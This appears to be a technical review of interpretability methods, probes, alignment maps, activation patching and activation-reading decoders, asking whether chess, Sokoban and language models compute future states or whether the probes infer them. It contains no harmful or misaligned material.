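Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained model gives its usual poor answer. After a swap, the inverse can produce an activation that makes even random later layers output the right name.

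The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including before training. As training went on, two-layer and then one-layer maps became sufficient. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. The complexity of the map therefore adds information to interchange accuracy, just as the complexity of a probe adds information to an accuracy curve.

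### Do the maps generalise?

These maps also worked on sentences not in the training data, so they were more than lookup tables of their training examples. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalized, but a further experiment gives a clue. When the test sentences used entirely different names from the training sentences, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well.

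Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply to the theorem on generalisation. They accept that, without limits on the map, every such network implements every algorithm. They are willing to keep this as a minimal definition of implementation because the map allows a researcher to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also help to predict what the network will do with new kinds of input or after more training, which a contrived map is unlikely to do.

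Testing on new inputs is a weaker safeguard for lookahead. It exposes a map that depends on particular names, but the exclusive-or map on the ring contains the ring's actual rule and works on all 1,048,576 states. That map would pass any generalisation test that kept the rule the same, as would a probe that simulates the future.

### Linear maps and what they assume

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if alignment maps have to be linear, because a rotation can't send activations to arbitrary places. But requiring linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps can miss a variable that the network encodes in another way, while unrestricted maps can find one anywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, and they advise researchers to use linear maps where there is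 reason to think that the encoding is linear.

Linear maps sometimes fail in practice, so their successes are informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained linear maps to find the carried digit when a model adds two numbers. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The carry may have been stored nonlinearly, or somewhere else.

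But a linear map can also succeed at a layer where the network has not yet computed the variable. Suppose again that the ring network has only copied a and b, and that its next layer computes

c = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

This layer depends only on the difference a − b. A rotation can turn that difference, up to a constant factor, into a single coordinate. Swapping this coordinate gives the base the source's difference, and the next layer then always outputs the source's future cell.

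For example, if the base cells are 1 and 1 and the source cells are 1 and 0, the swap keeps the base's sum of 2 and takes the source's difference of 1, so the patched cells are 1.5 and 0.5. The next layer outputs 1, as predicted, although no state of the ring contains those values. Interchange accuracy is 100%, while a linear probe on the same two cells does no better than chance. The alignment map outperforms the probe because the network's next layer supplies the nonlinear step.

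Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that the interchange accuracy of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

### What an untrained swap leaves open

Patching a whole position avoids all these difficulties because it uses no trained map, but it still can't show that the position holds a computed future state. Two ring networks could both output c but hold different information at the same position. One holds copies of a and b, which its later layers will combine, while the other has already combined them and holds only c. If we overwrite this position with the activation from any source, the first network computes a ⊕ b from the source's cells and the second passes on the source's c, so their outputs are the same for every possible swap.

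Swapping only part of the position could distinguish the two networks. If the first network stores a in a dedicated neuron, copying that neuron alone makes the output combine the source's a with the base's b, which would show that the network still held the two cells separately. But networks often spread a fact over many neurons, and finding the right combination of neurons usually requires training a map, as before.

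In chess, the activation on h4 might affect the choice of move only because it records that the rook can reach h4 now. The features that Lin and colleagues altered in Leela record the same kind of information.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for saying that an internal state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A probe can test the first criterion and a swap can test the second, but information about the present can pass both tests. Mistakes may reveal more. A researcher could look for positions in which Leela's activations encode the present board correctly but indicate a future rook move that the opponent can easily prevent, and in which Leela plays a sacrifice that works only if the rook makes that move. If the mistake were Leela's and not the probe's, a wrong forecast would explain it, whereas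 a correct description of the present would not.

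## What do the chess and Sokoban probes show once the probe's own work is discounted?

In both chess and Sokoban, researchers trained small probes to predict later moves and also intervened directly on the networks. The interventions on Leela, the chess network, do not depend on a trained probe, so they can support claims that its probe scores cannot. The Sokoban interventions use the probes' own weights, but those probes can compute much less on their own than the chess probes can.

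### Puzzles that a small network fails to solve

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they searched for positions where heuristics were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

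- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gives at most 10% probability to each of the solver's moves in the line.
- Leela gives each of these moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The third condition makes the future predictable, since nobody could name the third move in advance if the opponent had several good replies. But it also means the present position largely determines the future, which is one of the premises that let a probe simulate that future. The second move is deliberately easy to find. In 83% of the remaining puzzles it lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

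The first condition makes simulation by the probe less likely. Even when the small network receives the position just before the third move, it gives that move a probability of at most 10%. The probe has about 49,000 weights, an eighth as many as the small network, and has to predict the move's landing square two moves earlier. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the small network learned from ordinary chess, while the probe was trained on 70% of the puzzles and could learn what they have in common.

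### A probe with the form of an attention head

The probe copies the structure of L12H12, the twelfth attention head in Leela's twelfth layer, but its parameters are trained from scratch. The head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. It served as the template because, in 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight links t₁, the square where the first move lands, to the square where the third move lands. In the probe's score, vᵀAu + c, the matrix A is the product UᵀV, where U and V each have 32 rows and 768 columns, like the head's matrices. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from. The first probe reached its 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

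### What the 15% rules out

Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe got some useful information even from the untrained copy. For every square, Leela's input lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. Random layers can pass on these lists and the positions of the pieces.

The low score on the untrained copy shows that a probe of this form can't work out the third move from an arbitrary encoding of the board. Jenner and colleagues correctly conclude that the probe can't be "doing all the work". But the probe may still be computing part of the answer, if Leela's trained layers encode the current position in a form that leaves the probe only one easy step to find the move.

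The probe also receives part of the solution. The square t₁ comes from Leela's output, and the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so t₁ is always where the winning move lands. Good baselines would give the same square to a bilinear probe on the raw board and to a larger probe that receives the whole board. The paper and its appendices report neither, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 15% and 92% comes from lookahead and how much from a better description of the current position.

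The design does limit how much the probe can simulate, because the probe scores each candidate square from only two activations. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, these are the activations on g6 and on the candidate square. The probe does not receive the activation on d4, where the rook stands, so Leela must have brought any relevant facts about the rook to g6 or the candidate square.

### Evidence from Leela without a probe

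Jenner and colleagues also patched Leela's activations one square at a time, replacing them with activations from a slightly altered version of each puzzle. They generated a few hundred alterations per position, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that ruined the winning move for Leela but barely affected the small, weaker network. This choice makes it less likely that Leela's reaction comes from simple heuristics.

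At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They then set a single attention weight in L12H12 to zero, the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

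These experiments involve no trained map, but the landing square might still matter only because of what it records about the present board. Another experiment tests this more directly. Leela has heads whose links follow the moves of a particular piece, and the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, they cut the information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to d4, where the rook stands now. Leela could then still represent the move to h4, but would have trouble working out what the rook could do from there.

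In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect. There is no rook on h4 yet, so a map of what each piece attacks now would not need these links for White's rook. The links might still carry ordinary information about h4 to other pieces on the same lines, and cutting links from a random square only roughly controls for that. The simplest explanation is that Leela works out what the rook would attack after moving to h4, which is a simple form of lookahead.

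### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because Leela's internal behaviour differs greatly between these groups. In one group, the first two moves share a landing square and the next five land on five different squares. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square also had only a small effect. The evidence for lookahead to the seventh move is therefore weak, and Cruz describes that move as probably the limit of Leela's ability.

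In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, the fourth move (the opponent's) was harder to predict than the fifth (the solver's). This is evidence against the probe working forward one move at a time, because it would need the fourth move to find the fifth. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than its own.

The puzzles might also explain the result. The solver always has a single winning move, but the filter requires only the opponent's first reply to be predictable. By the fourth move, the opponent may have several equally good choices. If so, a probe on the raw board would have the same difficulty, just as seven steps are harder than eight for a probe on the ring. Cruz's baseline was a random network, so the experiment can't test this explanation.

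The results for attention heads and patching are more informative. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move's square to the first move's, mainly when the third and fourth moves share a landing square. This is the same pattern as a sacrifice and capture on the first two moves, shifted two moves later. A general mechanism that works at several distances is a more natural explanation for this result than a separate stored association for each distance.

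Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gives similar probabilities to two different first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move on one line often raised the probability of the first move on the other line. We would expect this if Leela uses each line's continuation to score its first move. The groups that Cruz plotted were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

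### Winning lines that Leela does not play

In the puzzles Sandmann and colleagues studied, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but Leela plays a different move. The bilinear probe still found the third move of the winning line in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the puzzles that Leela solves.

The position determines the winning line whatever Leela does, so a probe that simulated the line itself would succeed even when Leela doesn't play it. The probe's success on these puzzles therefore doesn't show that Leela computed the line. Its lower score doesn't show that Leela represents these lines less clearly, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on these puzzles, and the third move may simply be harder to predict.

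To find Leela's preferred move at an intermediate layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used Leela's own output head, instead of a probe, to compute move probabilities as usual. They trained nothing, so this method can't add any chess calculation from outside. However, it reveals only the first move, which a heuristic might also find.

The attention link in L12H12 connects this first move to the rest of the line. The researchers tested puzzles in which patching indicated lookahead and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting only this link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, Leela's ranking at that layer depended on information from the third move's square.

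The final layers then override this preference, apparently because they favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the second-to-last layer's activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. A test of lookahead that used only Leela's moves would have missed these cases.

### One square at a time in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of a Sokoban level, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels come from recording what the agent does in the rest of the level.

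Most squares are labelled "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. The researchers instead calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers, which combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The averages below are calculated from those scores, and the ranges cover the agent's three layers.

| Probe's input | Agent's next step: activations | Agent's next step: raw board | Box's next push: activations | Box's next push: raw board |
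|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Three-by-three patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, an online summary of the study, treats the gap in scores between probes on the activations and probes on the raw board as evidence that the agent represents both facts. For one-square probes, though, the gap was almost inevitable, because the baseline probe receives only one square of the board. It has to make the same prediction for every empty floor square, and it never predicted up, down or left. Even a probe of unlimited capacity would have failed on this input. The baseline scores kept rising as the patches grew to seven by seven squares, but all of these probes were linear.

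The better argument that the agent does the computation is that its probes can do very little. A one-square probe can't search the board for targets or trace a corridor, so it depends on information the agent has already brought to that square. The direction of the next push can depend on walls, boxes and targets far away, so the agent must have done most of the computation. However, some of what it computed might be facts about the present that help the probe, such as whether there is a clear path to a target on the right.

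Another experiment makes this alternative less likely. The researchers kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanging board. The probes became more accurate over these rounds. Since neither the board nor the probes had changed, the improvement had to come from the agent. Some of it may have occurred because the agent was still encoding the board in the earliest rounds, but a probe that simulated the future from a finished encoding should not have kept improving after that.

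The researchers also added a wall across an obvious route for a box after a level had begun, much like blocking a passage in a maze. In their examples, the probes then showed a new route around the wall, which a cached forecast would not provide. The probes also showed routes from boxes to targets in levels without the agent. In some of these levels the routes later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

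### Adding a route to the agent's activations

A linear probe has one learned vector for each answer. Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the activations of chosen squares to make the agent follow a different route. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

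At the third layer, the intervention worked in 98.8% of the levels that tested the agent's own path and 80.6% of those that tested a box's route. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. A fixed vector is the same for every board, so unlike a flexible alignment map, it can't compute a route.

But the agent never steps onto a wall, so the vector for "never" probably overlaps with the agent's representation of walls and may not represent a plan. Adding it along the short route might have much the same effect as blocking the route. When the researchers added only the direction vectors, without "never", the interventions worked less often. The drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route, so the results for boxes are better evidence that the agent follows a stored route.

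In another set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. If the agent pushes the box onto the target immediately, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't reach a second box at the far end. The agent failed all 200 of these levels without extra time to compute, but solved most of them with it. The researchers could often produce the same improvement by adding, at the second layer, the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor later. This changed what the agent did with the first box, as we would expect if the agent chooses its pushes to suit a path it will take later.

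### Box moves fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent of the same design on a standard set of hard levels. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can predict the agent's future actions from the network's hidden state, and if changing that state so that the probe predicts different actions makes the agent take those actions.

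The main Sokoban probe predicts the direction of a box's next push from 192 numbers at one square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe predicts a direction for each square, but not when the push will happen. If the agent chooses a route for its last box early and keeps to it, the probe can therefore predict those pushes for the rest of the level. The 50 steps measure how early the agent chooses its routes. They don't imply 50 successive steps of lookahead, so they aren't the same kind of horizon as the seven moves in chess.

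To test the second condition, the researchers changed the hidden state h by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to at least α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p/‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table shows how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The best case counts a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

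| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's own direction was fairly easy to predict, but interventions on it had little effect. One possible explanation is that the agent stores a plan for the boxes and the probe computes the agent's path from that plan. For example, the agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right. This would also fit the weak effect in the other study when the researchers added only directions to the agent's path.

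The agent's behaviour gives separate evidence that it uses extra time to compute. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these circles. During circles, the box probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels.

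Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares complete plans before choosing one, and they conclude with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. They could not find a stored value for each plan. The time the agent needed also did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm examined. Bush and colleagues nevertheless count the agent's revisions of unworkable routes as evidence that it evaluates plans.

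### How much computing each probe can do

The Sokoban probes leave the least room for simulation.

| Probe | Form | Input for one prediction | Weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, landing square | Bilinear | 768 numbers from each of two squares | 49,152 | Untrained network |
| Bush and colleagues, one square | Linear | 32 numbers from one square | 160 | Raw board |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, box's next push | Linear | 192 numbers from one square | 960 | None in the main results |

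The chess probe can multiply facts from two squares together, and the activations it reads are wide enough to hold many descriptions of the present board. A raw-board baseline therefore matters more for chess than for Sokoban, but only the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues includes one.

All three probes learned from examples labelled with future states, so they could have learned part of the rule that produces those states. In 2024, researchers tried to remove this possibility with a decoder that never received a future state as a training target. They tested it on the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. First, they trained a recurrent network to predict the number of living cells after a few steps. They then trained the decoder to reconstruct the starting grid from the network's first encoding, with an extra objective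 that rewarded realistic grids.

When the researchers applied this decoder to the network's later hidden states, its output resembled the later grids, with an average correlation between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the number of steps in the game and in the network. Some of this correlation may come from cells that don't change between steps. But the decoder had only learned to reverse the encoding of a starting grid, so it could not have learned the game's rules from examples of later grids.

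The method works only if the network stores future states in the same format as the present one. The researchers encouraged this by also training the network to count the cells in the starting grid. They also tried the decoder on a chess network similar to AlphaZero, without retraining that network. The decoder mostly produced the current position with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random, and only sometimes showed legal queen moves.

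The researchers say that either the chess network does not search or their method failed to detect it. They think networks probably plan with more abstract representations than complete boards, as a person planning a day thinks of driving to work without picturing every detail. The evidence from Leela and the Sokoban agents fits this explanation, because their future moves appear as information on individual squares, such as where a piece will land or which way a box will go. A decoder for complete boards could easily miss this information.

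## Do a language model's activations hold its future text, or does the probe infer it?

Unlike a chess puzzle, which has a single best line, a text can continue in many ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs the model usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The program then adds that token to the input, and the model predicts the next one. Even someone who knew everything about the prompt could still only assign probabilities to the word ten places later.

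Researchers can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token. The prompt then determines the whole continuation, so a probe that recovered the prompt and imitated the model would predict every later token correctly.

A small probe can't do that, but it can still guess well. "The" is a reasonable guess for a token at any distance ahead. If a text is about kidney disease, the next paragraph will probably mention kidneys, and if a line of code opens a bracket, a later token will close it. A probe can learn such regularities from its training examples and apply them to facts about the text so far, even if the model has computed nothing in advance about the text to come.

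*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a single activation reveals about later tokens. According to Nainani and colleagues, its linear probe could predict the model's leading candidates for a token four places ahead, but only from some layers.

### Preparing for later words, or helping them by accident

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for such results. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes features to help predict later tokens, even though they are no use for the next one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only the features it needs for the next token, and these happen to help with later tokens too.

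Suppose a text has reached "The nurse checked the patient's". The model needs information about the medical setting to predict "pulse", and the same information makes "doctor" more likely in the next sentence. A probe could therefore predict "doctor" better than word frequencies alone would, although the model computed nothing extra for that word.

Pre-caching can arise because later positions in a transformer use activations from earlier ones. When the model predicts a later token badly, training also adjusts the earlier computations that fed into the prediction. Wu and colleagues trained models without this adjustment, so that the computation at each position was trained only to predict the next token. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task where preparing for later tokens helped. On ordinary text, their results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, though pre-caching increased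 with model size.

Even pre-caching does not establish lookahead as defined at the start, because a model might, without computing any future word, copy a fact from the prompt to a place where a later position can easily access it.

### Do compressed codes avoid the problem?

The probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models* gave no clear answer even on an artificial grammar. The model had about 0.3 billion parameters and completed the grammar's sentences almost perfectly. Besides probing for later tokens, the researchers trained two-layer MLPs to predict the model's own last-layer activation at later positions. The error was about the same at every distance.

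An appendix gives two reasons to distrust such scores. The first is that some targets are easier to predict than others. Let X take one of ten equally likely values, none of them zero. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads X makes no mistakes on Y₁ and many on Y₂, even though X contains 1.66 bits of information about Y₂ and none about Y₁.

This is a good argument against comparing raw errors, but subtracting a baseline solves the problem. The best prediction of Y₂ has an average loss of 2.66 bits without X and 1 bit with it. The difference of 1.66 bits is exactly the mutual information between X and Y₂, and for Y₁ the difference is zero.

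The second example concerns usable information for linear regression, which equals R² times the variance of the target. If a researcher measures the target in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger and the score becomes a hundred times larger, though the network hasn't changed. Reporting R² alone avoids this problem, which doesn't arise for labels such as words because they have no units. Neither example involves a probe that computes the future itself.

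The researchers' replacement, mutual information between compressed codes, avoids training on examples of the future. But their own validation test shows that two codes can share information without any computation by the model.

In the hardest version of the test, the researchers defined two variables with 1,024 values each and chose how often the two would match. They represented each value by activations from 16 unrelated random texts. The codes correctly ranked the strength of the link between the variables. The researchers had themselves paired the activations, so the model had not computed the second variable from the first. A measure of shared information is supposed to detect such a link, whatever its cause.

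This matters for the researchers' most striking result, which comes from a model trained to find paths through small graphs from node 1 to node 2. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and in the shorter task the model must fill in two nodes between the start and the goal. The code for the prompt shared more information with the second missing node than with the first. The researchers suggest that the last step is less uncertain, and compare the pattern to working backwards from the goal. In the grammar, by contrast, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens later.

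The way the graphs are built offers a simpler explanation. Each graph has two correct paths and two decoys, and only the correct paths touch the goal. The goal's two neighbours can therefore be read directly from the prompt, and the second missing node must be one of them, whereas the start has at least four neighbours. A model that encoded only which nodes are next to the goal would produce the same pattern without having traced a path.

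The same objection applies to the evidence that the model considers alternatives. When the model gave one correct path, the prompt's code shared 6 to 8 times as much information with the other correct path as with a decoy in the shorter task, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much in the longer one. The paths share no intermediate nodes, but the other correct path also ends at the goal, while the decoy doesn't. *Before the Choice* avoided such clues by pairing prompts in which the same states swap roles.

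The codes also discard a lot of information. In the shorter task, the compressor reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was about three quarters the size of the activations. A weak link between codes could easily arise because the compressor dropped the plan.

### Rhymes at the end of a line

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the first line limits how the second can end. If the first line ends with "fright", the second might end with "night". *Where's the Plan?* tested whether models prepare the rhyme at the newline, before they write any of the second line.

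Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets. The researchers removed the second lines, had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families write new ones, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the resulting couplets to predict the final word. This word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than probes predicted the eighth token ahead in general text.

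In Gemma-3-27B, a probe at the newline was up to 38 percentage points more accurate than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3-1B, it was 11 points more accurate. The newline probe had no clear advantage in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it had one in the largest model of each family.

The researchers then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. For example, they replaced activations from a line ending in "fright" with those from one ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

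| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, although probes could find the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models too. The researchers suggest that the newline in these models may collect information that later computation doesn't use.

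In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Patching a single layer at the newline changed the rhyme in at most 63% of samples. The researchers traced most of this effect to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline. Altering only this copied information changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, while altering random sets of heads had no effect. These rates come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

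The patching test counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have stored only the required rhyme sound at the newline. The first line already determines that sound, and a probe could use it to predict the final word, since only a few common words rhyme with "fright" and one of the measures counted a probe as correct if the right token was among its top five guesses. The sound is of little use for predicting the first word of the second line, so moving it to the newline looks like pre-caching, but it doesn't show that Gemma had already selected "night".

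Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found evidence about particular words in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it" and found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the second line end with "habit" instead. A stored rhyme sound would be the same for both words, so it can't easily explain this change.

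### Plans in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for features of this kind in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, without training a probe. To find which later token a feature might stand for, they multiplied its direction by the model's output matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. This step can't learn to predict code, so it can't infer the continuation itself.

Researchers tested a language model on 60 short programming problems that it solved. By their definition, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. When it was about to write a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

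The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, features for a wrong token competed with those for the right one, and suppressing the wrong token's features led the model to produce the correct formula.

Another example shows why a feature's label also needs checking. The model had to write a program to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor n + 2. The researchers traced the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Judging by the usual wording of these prompts, the thing to be found was named only after that word. The model processes text from left to right, so a feature there could hardly contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but the feature may have represented something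 more general that also raised the score of "2".

Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there. They also leave a case undecided if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from Llama-3.2-3B. They count a plan as present if a decoder can recover information about content before the model writes it, but they acknowledge that a complex enough probe might infer a plan that isn't there.

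They took the activations at the break between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways. One decoder used a linear map to turn the activations into a vector that represents a passage of text, and a separate model turned that vector into words. The other, which needed no training, inserted the activations into a copy of Llama that was given only an empty prompt, and the copy then generated up to 128 tokens. Like V-probing, this second decoder uses the full depth of the language model.

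The table shows how close the results came to the paragraph the model wrote. Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The last column gives the share of results that matched the original in at least moderate detail.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Matching details |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | not given |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 3% |
| Copy of Llama with the activations inserted | 0.43 | 15% |
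| First five tokens of the real paragraph, no earlier text | 0.50 | 17% |
| All of the earlier text | 0.82 | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations hold about as much information as five or more tokens of the future text. This is a reasonable measure of what a decoder can recover, but as evidence of a plan it needs a better baseline, such as a decoder given the title or the previous paragraph without the activations. Consecutive paragraphs of an article usually share a subject, and the activations encode what the article is about. The linear map produced a paragraph in the same general field or closer in 76% of cases but rarely got the details right, as we would expect of a decoder given only the subject.

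The last row also shows that Llama, given the earlier text without the saved activations, writes a much closer match than either decoder.

Another experiment gives better evidence about timing. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and used the method that needs no training to decode text from the activations around the paragraph break. Over 20 pairs of topics, the decoded text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

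In a related experiment where the prompt named both topics, the earlier activations also contained the second topic, but the decoder's output didn't mention it. So this decoder doesn't just recover the whole prompt and continue from there. The simplest explanation is that the model retrieves its next topic when it reaches the break, which requires no plan for the sentences that follow.

### Language models as probes

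The most expressive probes are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. They insert activations from a target model into a second model, the decoder, and train the decoder to answer questions about them in plain language. The training answers come from text the researchers already have. For example, they might instruct the target to talk about quantum mechanics, take activations from the conversation that follows, and train the decoder to say how the assistant will behave.

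In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks and found that they answered unfamiliar kinds of questions better. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training includes predicting the tokens before or after a sequence of activations. Predicting the later tokens trains a decoder to produce future text from present activations, which is what makes a probe's success hard to interpret.

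Such a decoder can succeed by recovering the prompt, or enough of it, from the activations and then continuing the text or answering the question from its own knowledge. This is the probe F ∘ h⁻¹ again, but unlike a small MLP, which can't imitate a language model, a decoder that started as a copy of the target already contains almost everything it needs to compute F. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this problem text inversion and says that it makes these decoders hard to evaluate.

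### What the decoder already knows

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this. It defines privileged information as information that can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The test questions were about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text, rather than later text, but the same controls apply to both.

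They used Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder. In one control, they gave the model the original text and no activations. In another, they trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. The table gives averages over six kinds of facts.

| What the answer was based on | Correct |
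|---|---|
| Activations, decoder trained on LatentQA (average of layers 1–15) | 64% |
| Activations from layer 15 only, same decoder | 61% |
| The original text | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from layer 15 | 64% |

So the decoder's score gives no reason to think that it learned anything from the target beyond what was in the text. Reconstruction was much less accurate from a single activation than from the activations at every position in the text.

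To test whether the decoder could report facts that only the target had learned, the researchers trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned these facts, but the decoder, which had never been trained on the biographies, got 0% of the questions right for each of the six attributes. In another version, the attributes were real and fitted stereotypes about the people's names, and the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people so that stereotypes no longer helped.

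The reverse experiment gave the invented facts to the decoder and not to the target. The decoder still scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, although it should have failed if it only read out information from the target. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but even the list of answers came from the decoder's own training.

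The reversed experiment comes closest to testing for lookahead. Suppose the decoder has memorised a poem that was not in the target's training data. If the decoder is given the target's activations from the end of the first line and correctly outputs the last word of the second line, that word must have come from the decoder.

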